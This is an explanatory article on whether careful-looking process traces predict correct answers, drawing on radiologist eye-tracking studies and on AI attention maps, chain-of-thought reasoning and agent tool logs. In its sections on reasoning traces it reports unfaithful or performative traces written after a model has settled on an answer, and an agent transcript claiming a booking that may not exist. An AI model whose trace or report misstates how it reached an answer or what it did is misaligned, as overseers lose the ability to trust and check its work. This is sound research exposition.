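# Whether Careful-Looking Process Predicts Correct Answers, in Human Experts and AI Systems

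## What is a process trace, and what would make it a sign of reliability?

A process trace is any observable record of how a person or machine reached an answer, such as the path a radiologist's eyes took over a scan or the reasoning a language model writes before it replies. People rely on these records when they cannot check an answer directly. An answer seems safer to believe if the record shows a thorough search, step-by-step work and a check of the result. Researchers in both radiology and machine learning have asked how well these signs of care predict correct answers.

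In one question from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), AI models saw a picture full of coloured rings and had to count how many were exactly the same colour as one marked ring. The answer is 106. The models wrote out what reads like a survey, going region by region and noting coordinates. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, given three tries, answered 56, 78 and 121. Three other models gave answers from 16 to 171, and none of the twelve answers was right, although the benchmark includes only questions that three people have independently solved. Su and colleagues picked this case from questions that all four models had failed, and they warn that it shows neither how common the pattern is nor whether the written counting caused the error. One wrong count with careful-looking working proves little about other answers, so testing whether such working predicts correctness requires comparing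 many traces, some with right answers and some with wrong ones.

### Four kinds of trace

**Gaze.** An eye tracker is a camera system that records where the eyes point, many times a second. Software groups the recording into fixations, which are pauses on one spot, and calculates dwell time, the total time spent looking at a region. Coverage is the share of the image the person has looked at. These measures don't establish what the person noticed, since radiologists can miss abnormalities they have looked straight at.

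**Attention maps.** These come from inside a model, and reading one takes some knowledge of the transformer, the design behind most current language models and vision-language models (VLMs, which answer in text about images). A transformer cuts its input into tokens: pieces of words and, in a VLM, small patches of the image. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, learned matrices convert each token's vector into three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the layer multiplies i's query with the key of every token j available to it and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

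a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the numbers a(i, j) are the attention weights. The layer sums the value vectors using these weights, adds the sum to token i's own vector, and runs the result through another small network. A token's vector after a layer is called its hidden state. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next word.

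When a researcher lays the attention weights from an answer word over the image patches, the resulting heat map looks much like a gaze plot, but the two are only loosely comparable. Each layer does this calculation many times in parallel, so one word yields many maps, and the researcher has to pick one or average them. A weight also gives only the proportion in which a patch's value vector entered the sum, not what the vector contained. After a few layers, that vector may include information from other parts of the image. Researchers also train small classifiers, called hidden-state probes, to read information from hidden states, such as whether an answer is likely to be correct.

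**Reasoning traces.** A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. The public often sees something else, because OpenAI has withheld the raw text since 2024 and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available records from closest to the computation to furthest from it: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. Information can be lost at each step. For example, a summary may drop the hedges and backtracking that a reader needs to judge how sure the model was.

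**Tool logs.** An agent is a model that acts by calling software, for example to search, run code, edit files or make bookings. Its tool log, also called its trajectory, records the calls and what they returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that tool logs have an advantage over prose, because an evaluator can replay the calls and compare what the agent claimed with what happened.

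### Useful, valid, faithful, predictive

A trace can be good in four different ways, and arguments about AI reasoning tend to slide from one to another.

A trace is **useful** if producing it helps the system get the answer. The structure of language models gives a reason to expect this. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot continue for as many steps as a hard problem may need. Writing down an intermediate result puts it into the input for the next pass, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. Eye movements are useful because people see fine detail only near the point of gaze.

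**Validity** is whether the steps correctly derive the answer from the problem. Nwadike and colleagues ask that each step be correct under the rules of its domain and that the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. When the problem is an image, steps can agree with one another and still be invalid because they rest on something the image doesn't show. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a scan of a ureterocele, a ballooning at the lower end of the tube that drains the kidney. The kidneys looked normal, but the model reported multiple cysts in both and concluded that the patient had polycystic kidney disease, which would have been a sensible diagnosis if the cysts had been there. Gaze plots and attention maps have no steps to check, so validity applies only to reasoning traces and, in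 part, to tool logs.

A trace is **faithful** if it shows what determined the answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A faithful trace can be full of mistakes, if those mistakes led to the answer. A trace can also be useful without being faithful. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine openly available models and seven reasoning benchmarks, and reports that models often settle on an answer internally before the written reasoning ends. Such text may improve accuracy and still mislead readers about when the answer formed.

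**Predictive value** is how much seeing a feature of the trace should change one's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. It is the property most directly useful to a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. Unlike the other properties, it can't be found by studying a single trace. Finding it requires comparing many answers, some with the feature and some without.

Four invented arithmetic programs, each of which prints something before its answer, show that any of the properties can hold alone:

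- Program A prints a row of dots. The extra computing steps make it more accurate, but the dots derive nothing, report nothing, and look the same before right and wrong answers. Its trace is only useful.
- Program B copies every answer from a flawless answer key and then prints a textbook derivation. The derivation is valid. It played no part in producing the answer, and it cannot raise anyone's estimate, because the program is always right anyway.
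- Program C prints "I guessed", and it did, every time. The line is faithful and has no other merit.
- Program D prints "short question" whenever the question has fewer than ten words. Short questions happen to be easier, so answers that carry the line are right more often. The line predicts, and does nothing else.

Some trained models resemble Program A. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether a trace can be useful without being valid. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. For one model, they scrambled the words and symbols in roughly the first 30% of the sentences of each training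 trace. The model learned to write scrambled openings too, and never produced a valid trace. Yet on problems needing 15 operations, the longest in its training range, it got 75% right, against 25% for a model trained to answer with no trace.

### Which probability a reader needs

Predictive value is a matter of conditional probability, and it is easy to condition on the wrong thing. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on nothing but valid traces and tested it on 4,096 problems that needed 23 operations, well beyond its training. It got 2,376 right, and 750 of those right answers came with an invalid trace. So

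P(invalid trace | correct answer) = 750 / 2,376 = 31.6%

That number is for someone who already knows that the answer is right and wonders whether the working is sound as well. It is an important number for anyone who wants to treat correct answers as proof of good reasoning. A reader of traces is in the opposite position, with the trace on the table and the correctness unknown. The same experiment produced 1,735 valid traces, of which 1,626 ended in a right answer:

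P(correct answer | valid trace) = 1,626 / 1,735 = 93.7%

Among the 2,361 invalid traces, 750 came with a right answer, which is 31.8% (the closeness to 31.6% is a coincidence). The model was right 58% of the time overall. Learning whether its trace was valid therefore moved the estimate a long way, up to 94% or down to 32%, in the very data that yield the discouraging headline figure. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

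P(correct | valid) = P(valid | correct) × P(correct) / P(valid)

The middle term, P(correct), is the base rate: how often the system is right before anyone looks at the trace.

The checker was a program with access to the full structure of each problem, but it ignored which operation combined two quantities, so a trace could pass and still end in a wrong answer. Of the 750 invalid traces that ended in right answers, 384 had no errors in syntax or arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem itself. A person skimming for plausibility would probably have passed many of them. The 93.7% figure applies only to traces that passed this check, and merely looking valid is a weaker sign of reliability.

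### Three measures and a base rate

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measure habits in reasoning traces, such as self-correction, with a quantity they call Behavioral Lift. It is accuracy when the behaviour is present minus accuracy when it is absent:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Lift suits features that are either there or not. For a signal that comes in amounts, such as seconds of dwell time, researchers can use the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two variables is a yes or no:

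r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average signal among correct answers, M₀ is the average among wrong ones, s is the signal's standard deviation over all answers, and p is the share of answers that are correct. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a signal scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

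AUROC = P(S_correct > S_wrong) + ½ P(S_correct = S_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 700 are right. It double-checks its work in 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-checks | 630 | 240 | 870 | 72.4% |
| Does not | 70 | 60 | 130 | 53.8% |
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70.0% |

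The Lift is 72.4 − 53.8 = 18.6 points, but a reader who sees the model double-check should raise the estimate only from 70% to 72.4%, because the model double-checks in 87% of all answers. In general, the rise equals the Lift times the share of answers that *lack* the behaviour, here 18.6 × 0.13 = 2.4 points. A missing double-check is more informative, since it lowers the estimate to 53.8%. The other measures for the same table make the relationship look weaker than the Lift does: r is 0.14 and the AUROC is 0.55.

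None of these figures can replace the base rate. If the same model takes a harder test, where it gets only 20% of answers right, and still double-checks 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the AUROC is still 0.55. But a double-checked answer now has a 22% chance of being right.

### When difficulty does the work

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions with 90% accuracy and hedges in 10% of its traces. It answers another 500 hard questions with 40% accuracy and hedges in 70% of its traces. Suppose also that, within each group, hedging is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

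| | Right when it hedges | Right when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 of 50 (90%) | 405 of 450 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 140 of 350 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Pooled | 185 of 400 (46%) | 465 of 600 (77.5%) |

Hedging has a Lift of about −31 points when the two groups are pooled, but zero within each group. The whole effect arises because hard questions lead to both hedging and errors. Radiology has the same problem, because a difficult scan can lead to both longer looks and more mistakes.

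Whether the pooled figure is wrong depends on what the reader knows. A reader who doesn't know how hard the question is is right to trust a hedged answer less, because hedging is a sign of difficulty, but a reader who already knows the question is hard learns nothing more from the hedge. If a developer trains the model to stop hedging, it will give just as many wrong answers and sound more confident in them.

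Nyandwi and colleagues warn against reading Lift as cause and effect, since a model may show a behaviour because it is already on the right track. To control for difficulty, they had a model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces with and without a given behaviour on the *same* problem. This is a much fairer test of whether the behaviour predicts correct answers independently of difficulty, though it still cannot show that the behaviour improves the answers.

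The final answer can make a trace redundant, just as known difficulty can. Li and colleagues gave models questions with a hint that a supposed expert had endorsed a wrong option. They then asked a second model to detect from the trace and the answer whether the hint had changed the result. The second model classified all 22 test cases correctly, but so did a rule that used only the final answer.

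## How do experts look straight at something and miss it?

Much of the eye-tracking research on radiologists concerns the search for lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancer. Experienced radiologists miss many of them. In the 1970s, the radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eye movements during this search and sorted the missed nodules by how the eyes had moved near them.

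### Three kinds of missed nodule

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted missed nodules into three kinds of error. If the reader's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, they counted a search error. (One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) If the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, they counted a recognition error, meaning that the reader had not picked the nodule out from the surrounding tissue. If the gaze stayed longer, they counted a decision error, meaning that the reader had picked the nodule out and then wrongly dismissed it.

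| Type of miss | Gaze near the nodule | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never within 2.8° | about 30% |
| Recognition error | Less than 600 ms | about 25% |
| Decision error | More than 600 ms | about 45% |

Readers had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. But to judge a reader by a gaze plot, we need to know how often a reader looks at a nodule and then fails to report it. Suppose a reader reported 70 of 100 nodules, having looked at all 70, and missed the other 30 in Kundel and Nodine's proportions, 21 after looking at them and nine without looking. The reader then reported 77% of the 91 nodules they looked at and none of the nine they never looked at. In this example, looking at a nodule makes finding it much more likely, even though most misses involve a look.

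The 600 ms cut-off is the weakest part of the scheme. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise. Any single cut-off will therefore misclassify some errors. For example, a reader might need a full second to make out a faint nodule behind a rib. If that reader gave up after 800 ms, the rule would count the nodule as recognised and rejected. Other researchers have set the cut-off at 1,000 ms. Brunyé and colleagues add that a long look may just mean the reader is struggling to identify the object.

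Berbaum and colleagues, whose work Adamo and colleagues review, tried to classify misses without timing the radiologists' gaze. They had radiologists describe their search aloud while reading chest X-rays with more than one abnormality, which showed whether the radiologists were consciously considering a spot. By this method, fewer of the misses were decision errors. But the radiologists also missed less when they talked, so the method changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure. The split between recognition and decision errors therefore remains uncertain. The finding that readers had looked at most of the missed nodules doesn't depend on that split, only on how close to a nodule their gaze had to fall to count as looking at it.

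Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found an even more lopsided pattern when they tracked the eye movements of four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest X-rays that contained 33 nodules. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, and for more than one second in 65% of the misses. In the full set of 81 nodules, which seven radiologists read, the missed nodules were about as conspicuous as the detected ones on a measure that combined size, contrast and sharpness of edge. Manning and colleagues suggest that a nodule can look so much like normal anatomy that a reader who sees it clearly still can't tell the two apart. The finding that the radiologists looked at every missed nodule may be peculiar to this group of four, but such long looks are hard to explain as carelessness.

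The proportions also depend on the type of image. A chest X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, so ribs and blood vessels overlap the lungs. A CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections that the reader scrolls through, so structures overlap much less. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on such stacks, cites a lung CT study with relatively few decision errors. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. The 30/25/45 split describes missed nodules on chest X-rays and may not carry over to other tasks.

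### A gorilla in a lung scan

Kundel and Nodine studied things that readers were trying to find. People also miss fully visible, unexpected objects while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes between basketball players in a video, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

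In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, where it faded in and out over five slices. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a critical review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024). The researchers then asked each radiologist three increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed. Twenty of the 24 (83%) had not seen the gorilla.

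More than half of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report that the 20 spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five slices containing the gorilla and 329 ms on the gorilla. The 329 ms average seems to include the radiologists who never looked at it. If so, those who did look spent longer, though no more than about 600 ms on average. Wu and Wolfe class most of the misses as recognition errors, in which a radiologist looked at the gorilla but did not register anything strange. They think decision errors, in which a radiologist noticed something odd but chose not to mention it, are very unlikely.

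The comparison group, 25 people with no medical training, were worse at finding nodules, and all of them missed the gorilla. The only four people in the study who noticed it were radiologists. This may mean that expertise gave the radiologists some protection, but if expertise made no difference, all four would still be radiologists about one time in twenty. Hults and colleagues consider the numbers too small to settle the matter. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants from various fields and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, though the data were compatible with no difference.

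Radiologists have objected that a gorilla is a poor stand-in for a missed disease, and Wu and Wolfe accept the point. A radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that the same scan could show lung cancer, but has no reason to expect a gorilla. Ignoring a gorilla doesn't harm the patient and may even be part of reading efficiently. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They interpret this as a probable sign of skill, since experts filter out what is irrelevant to the match. Drew, Võ and Wolfe showed that an expert's eyes can rest on a large, strange object without the expert noticing it, but their 83% miss rate is not an estimate of how often radiologists miss disease.

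### A tumour in place of the gorilla

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), a team that again included Drew, repeated the experiment with real disease. In *The invisible breast cancer*, they asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in seven chest CT scans. Besides 11 nodules, the last scan, from a real patient, showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across, visible on 17 of the 66 slices, and lymphadenopathy (abnormal, typically swollen, lymph nodes). The instructions mentioned neither. After the last scan, the radiologists answered yes-or-no questions, first about whether anything had seemed different and then specifically about breast cancer and lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 (66%) had missed the breast mass, and 15 (30%) had missed the lymph nodes.

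The researchers then showed the same scan, along with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists, but this time asked them to tick the abnormalities present from a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass, lymphadenopathy and pneumonia. Only one radiologist missed the breast mass and three missed the lymphadenopathy. Nobody ticked either for the normal scan, so the group was not just ticking everything.

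The tumour was therefore easy to see for anyone who had it in mind. It is less clear how much a milder change of instructions would help, because the second group read two scans instead of the first group's seven, worked online on their own screens, and had the words "breast mass" in front of them. An instruction to report anything abnormal, with no list, might have had a smaller effect.

The radiologists who missed the breast mass were about as experienced and skilled as those who saw it. They had an average of 12.1 years of experience, against 12.8, and found 58% of the lung nodules, against 60%, so checking their work on the assigned task would not have raised concern. The groups differed somewhat more in gaze. Radiologists who reported the mass had looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, and those who missed it for half a second. But the times varied so widely within each group that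 Williams and colleagues considered the evidence for a difference too weak to rely on. Noticing the mass may also have caused some of the extra looking.

Hults and colleagues question whether this was inattentional blindness in the strict sense, which requires the object to be completely unexpected. The scan contained two unexpected findings, and a radiologist who spotted one may have started looking for others. This distinction makes no difference to the patient. A more practical limitation is that the breast mass and lymph node results all come from one scan, and the radiologists knew their answers would not affect any patient.

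Hospital records suggest that such misses also happen in practice. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT*, reviewed the chest scans of 84 patients who received a breast cancer diagnosis 3 to 18 months later. The original radiologists had missed the cancer in 54 of them, or 64%. This nearly matches the laboratory figure, but the cancers were different. The hospital radiologists were more likely to miss lesions that were smaller than 9 mm or stood out less after the injection of contrast dye, so poor visibility explains part of the hospital rate but can't explain the laboratory one.

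### Why it happens

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) offers a single explanation for misses of this kind, from typos to tumours. It argues that the visual processes that serve people well in most situations are bound to produce some of these errors. Brigham and Women's Hospital (2022), where Jeremy Wolfe directs a laboratory, explains that "normal" means a miss is no sign of faulty eyesight. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) summarises the model as three processes, any of which can produce a miss. The visual system selects some items for attention, gathers evidence about what they are, and at some point stops searching.

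Selection depends on what the person expects to find and where. Someone searching for nodules gives priority to things that are small, white and round, and a dark gorilla has none of these features. Twice as many radiologists noticed the lymph nodes as the breast mass, possibly because the nodes lay inside the chest wall, nearer to where a nodule could be, while the mass lay outside it. People can also miss targets they know may appear. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people searched for three specific pictures and for any member of three broad categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. They found the specific pictures easily but missed more than 30% of the items from the categories. A radiologist who has to report "anything else of importance" faces a similar problem, with a much vaguer category.

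Gathering enough evidence to identify an object takes time, and the eyes often move on within a third of a second. If that is too short for a particular object, the person makes a recognition error, looking at the object without learning what it is. More time does not always help. Manning's radiologists spent several seconds looking at the nodules they missed, and the image may not have contained enough information to tell a nodule from a blood vessel.

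People stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Brunyé and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which untrained observers found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. Cancer appears in 1% or fewer of screening mammograms. When Karla Evans and colleagues slipped test cases into a clinic's normal workflow, radiologists missed substantially more cancers than when they read the same cases in a laboratory where half were abnormal. A radiologist's hit rate in an eye-tracking experiment may therefore be higher than the same radiologist's hit rate at work.

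Finding one abnormality can also make a reader miss another. Adamo and colleagues report that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error. The old name for the effect, "satisfaction of search", implies that the reader finds something, feels satisfied and stops. Berbaum's group tested this with pairs of chest X-rays that were identical except that one had a simulated nodule added. The extra nodule made radiologists worse at detecting the original abnormality, but they spent just as long on the image. In a related study by Samuel and colleagues, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Stopping early can't be the main cause of misses like these, although a laboratory study found that people who searched for less time after finding a first target missed more second targets.

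Two other theories have some support. One is that finding a target uses up attention and memory. In simplified displays, people searching for Ts among shapes like an L found the second T more often when the first vanished once they had found it. They also tended to miss the second if their eyes reached it within about 200 to 500 ms of landing on the first. The other theory is that finding a target primes people to look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike, and fewest when they were identical.

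Early laboratory studies exaggerated the effect because of a difficulty confound related to the one described earlier. When there are two targets, people usually find the easier one first, so second targets are harder than average. Comparing them with single targets makes finding the first target look more harmful than it was. When researchers compared the same target with and without another target present, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

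### Looked but failed to see

After a collision, drivers often say that they looked but failed to see the other road user, as *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* notes. These statements are weak evidence by themselves, since a driver who never looked has a reason to lie, but experiments make them more believable. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed a person standing beside it, even though their task was to look for hazards. Nartker and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study with eye tracking, in which drivers waiting to pull out sometimes looked directly at an approaching motorcycle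 and then failed to report it. These failures were more common when drivers made more head movements between looking at the motorcycle and reporting. Checking the rest of the junction may have made some drivers forget a motorcycle they had seen.

When an expert looks at something and misses it, an eye tracker can't show whether they paid attention to it, because people can look at one thing while attending to another. Wu and Wolfe explain that attention shifts faster and more often than the eyes do. Radiologists who saw a chest X-ray for only 200 ms, too briefly to look around it, still classified about 70% of the images correctly, so they must have taken in parts of the image that they never looked at directly. A radiologist's eyes can also be on a tumour while their attention is on the lung beside it.

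When people don't report an object, it is also unclear whether they failed to see it. *Six ways of failing to see* lists possibilities ranging from complete blindness to the object, through blurred or unconscious perception, to seeing it and then forgetting or doubting it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, an experimental study, provides evidence that doubt plays a part. People who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when guessing where the object had been or what colour it was. Trials with no unexpected object also showed that people are generally reluctant to say they noticed something. Some of the radiologists who "missed" the gorilla or the tumour may have faintly perceived it but not trusted what they saw.

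How to prevent a miss depends on its cause. Nartker and colleagues point out that training or different incentives could make an overcautious observer more willing to speak up, and that rehearsal could help one who forgets. Neither would help a driver who never perceived the motorcycle. That driver needs the motorcyclist to wear more visible clothing.

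## Does more thorough looking make a reader more accurate?

To avoid missed findings, radiology textbooks typically recommend inspecting every image in the same order. One version for chest X-rays starts at the windpipe and moves on to the roots of the lungs, the lung lining and diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the lungs themselves, and finally the soft tissue and bone. This mental checklist should help readers cover the whole image, and full coverage should help them miss less. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, tested both steps of this argument in two experiments.

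### Looking in order and looking everywhere

In their first experiment, Kok and colleagues tracked the eyes of 11 final-year medical students, 10 residents (doctors training as radiologists) and 9 radiologists as they diagnosed chest X-rays. They analysed only the five normal images, because an abnormality draws the eyes away from their usual route. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and defined coverage as the share of the 49 cells in which the eyes paused at least once. To measure orderliness, they listed the cells in the order each person first visited them and counted the changes needed to turn the list for one image into the list for another. They then divided that count by the number of cells visited, giving a score of 0 for identical routes and close to 1 for routes with almost nothing in common.

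| | Coverage | Difference between routes | Viewing time | Correctly called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62.9% | 0.89 | 39.5 s | 74.6% |
| Residents | 57.5% | 0.88 | 27.7 s | 85.5% |
| Radiologists | 49.6% | 0.85 | 18.4 s | 91.1% |

The radiologists looked at less of the image than the students and may have judged it more accurately (the difference fell just short of statistical significance). Their routes were more consistent than the students', but at 0.85 they were still far from the fixed order that most radiologists say they use. Among people with the same level of training, coverage had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = −0.06). This is weak evidence about missed disease, because none of the five images showed any disease and the only possible mistake was a false alarm. With only 30 readers, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate correlation.

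The second experiment did include disease. Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 second-year medical students to one of three training videos, which covered the same eight diseases but taught different ways of looking. One group was taught the textbook order, another to divide the image into nine segments and inspect them all in any order, and the third to look at whatever attracted their attention. The students then searched 22 X-rays containing 54 abnormalities and clicked on each one they found.

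| Training | Coverage | Abnormalities found | Time before the eyes reached an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook order | 64.6% | 45% | 12.0 s |
| All nine segments | 66.7% | 39% | 10.6 s |
| Whatever attracts attention | 59.7% | 47% | 6.7 s |

The students who were taught to look at every part of the image covered the most of it but found the fewest abnormalities. Kok and colleagues suspect that dividing the image by position rather than by anatomy distracted these students from the task. Across all three groups, the correlation between coverage and the share of abnormalities found was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. But the single training session had raised coverage by at most seven percentage points, and students often abandoned their method when they spotted something obvious. Months of practice might have a different effect.

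Other studies of systematic search have had mixed results. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes a second training study in which students covered more of the image without becoming more accurate. In another, physician assistants who learned a search pattern found more nodules, but the researchers didn't track their eyes, so it's unclear whether they looked at more of the image. In an early study of radiologists' search, the only reader who followed a reproducible route failed to report findings that less consistent readers caught.

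### Drillers and scanners

Coverage seems to matter more in CT. Drew's team found that the 24 radiologists in the gorilla study used two broad strategies to search for nodules. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, then moved to another part. "Scanners" looked across a whole slice before moving to the next. Waite and colleagues report that drillers found 60% of the nodules and scanners 48%. *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT* reports that drillers also covered more of the lungs and made fewer search errors, which are misses in which the eyes never reach the nodule. For the whole group, about a third of the missed nodules were search errors.

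The radiologists chose their own strategies, so these figures can't show that drilling caused the better results. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* points out that the drillers tended to have more experience with chest CT. Experience could explain both the drilling and the accuracy. *Characteristics of expert search behavior in volumetric medical image interpretation* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tracked 50 radiologists and controlled for experience. Drilling was still associated with better accuracy, and greater coverage strongly predicted it. This is the best evidence that thorough looking matters, but it is still a correlation. Conscientious radiologists may both cover more of the lung and think harder about what they see.

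Waite and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by assigning strategies to residents. They report that residents taught to drill did better than those taught to scan. However, none of the residents normally scanned, and only the scanning group had to give up a familiar method, which may account for some of the gap. A better test would use readers with no established habits or give people long practice at both methods.

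Coverage might predict accuracy in CT and not in X-rays because the two display the chest differently. An X-ray shows the whole chest at once, so an experienced reader can pick out suspicious spots with peripheral vision and skip the rest. A small nodule in a CT scan appears on only a few slices, and a reader who is looking elsewhere during those slices may never see it. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, report that readers can detect nodules within an area around the point of gaze of about 5 degrees for X-rays and 2.7 degrees for CT. In one CT study they review, readers had less than a 1% chance of finding a nodule if their gaze stayed more than 50 pixels away from it.

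Coverage percentages also depend on how large an area researchers assume a reader takes in at each pause. Drew's team calculated that radiologists covered 69% of the lung on average, while another team calculated 26.7% for a similar task, although that smaller area included about 75% of the nodules. Wu and Wolfe therefore trust comparisons between readers more than any absolute percentage. They also doubt that full coverage is a sensible goal, since people can skip places where what they're looking for is unlikely to be.

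### Long looks at things left unreported

How long a reader looks at a spot can be more informative than how much of the image they cover. Readers usually dismiss normal tissue quickly. Van De Luecht and Reed report that readers make 50% to 80% of their correct decisions to leave a spot unreported within the first second. Manning and colleagues found that readers often look longer at nodules they miss than at normal tissue. In one study, every decision to leave a spot unreported after more than three seconds of looking was wrong, though Van De Luecht and Reed warn against generalising from it.

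A long look is a warning sign only when the radiologist then reports nothing, because radiologists also look for a long time at nodules they go on to report. To see how useful this sign might be, suppose radiologists look at 200 spots without reporting them, and 20 of these are missed nodules. Suppose also that they look for more than a second at 65% of the missed nodules (the share in Manning's study) and 30% of the normal spots.

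| Time spent looking | Missed nodules | Normal spots | Total | Share that are nodules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 second | 13 | 54 | 67 | 19% |
| 1 second or less | 7 | 126 | 133 | 5% |

In this invented example, a spot that got a long look is almost four times as likely to be a nodule as one that got a short look. But four out of five spots that got a long look are normal, so the reader would need to look again before changing the report.

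### Showing readers where they looked

People have a poor memory for where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. The viewers did no better than when guessing where someone else would have looked. An eye tracker can record this information, and in 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski used one to give feedback to radiologists searching for lung nodules. The radiologists read each image a second time, with marks on the places where their gaze had lingered. Van De Luecht and Reed put the improvement from this kind of feedback at 16%, but the evidence is thin, since they list only three readers for the 1990 study.

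Later trials found little benefit from showing people where they had looked. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which 109 people searched for faint ovals and rectangles, mostly in outdoor photographs. In some, people could call up a display of the areas they had or hadn't looked at. In another, a grey mask covered the picture and cleared only where they looked. In the last two, they gave an answer, saw the ten areas they had looked at the least, and could then change their answer. Only one experiment showed a benefit, and it disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with targets in half of the pictures instead of a quarter. They concluded that the benefit was probably a false positive, partly because the display had highlighted the target's location in only about 8% of trials with a target.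 Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, also marked the areas people had already searched, and found no benefit in three of four studies.

The early and later trials gave people different information. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "search displays", which mark everywhere a person looked, from "decision displays", which mark only where they looked for a long time. Search displays can help only with targets the person never looked at, while decision displays are for targets they looked at and dismissed. Most of the positive results come from decision displays.

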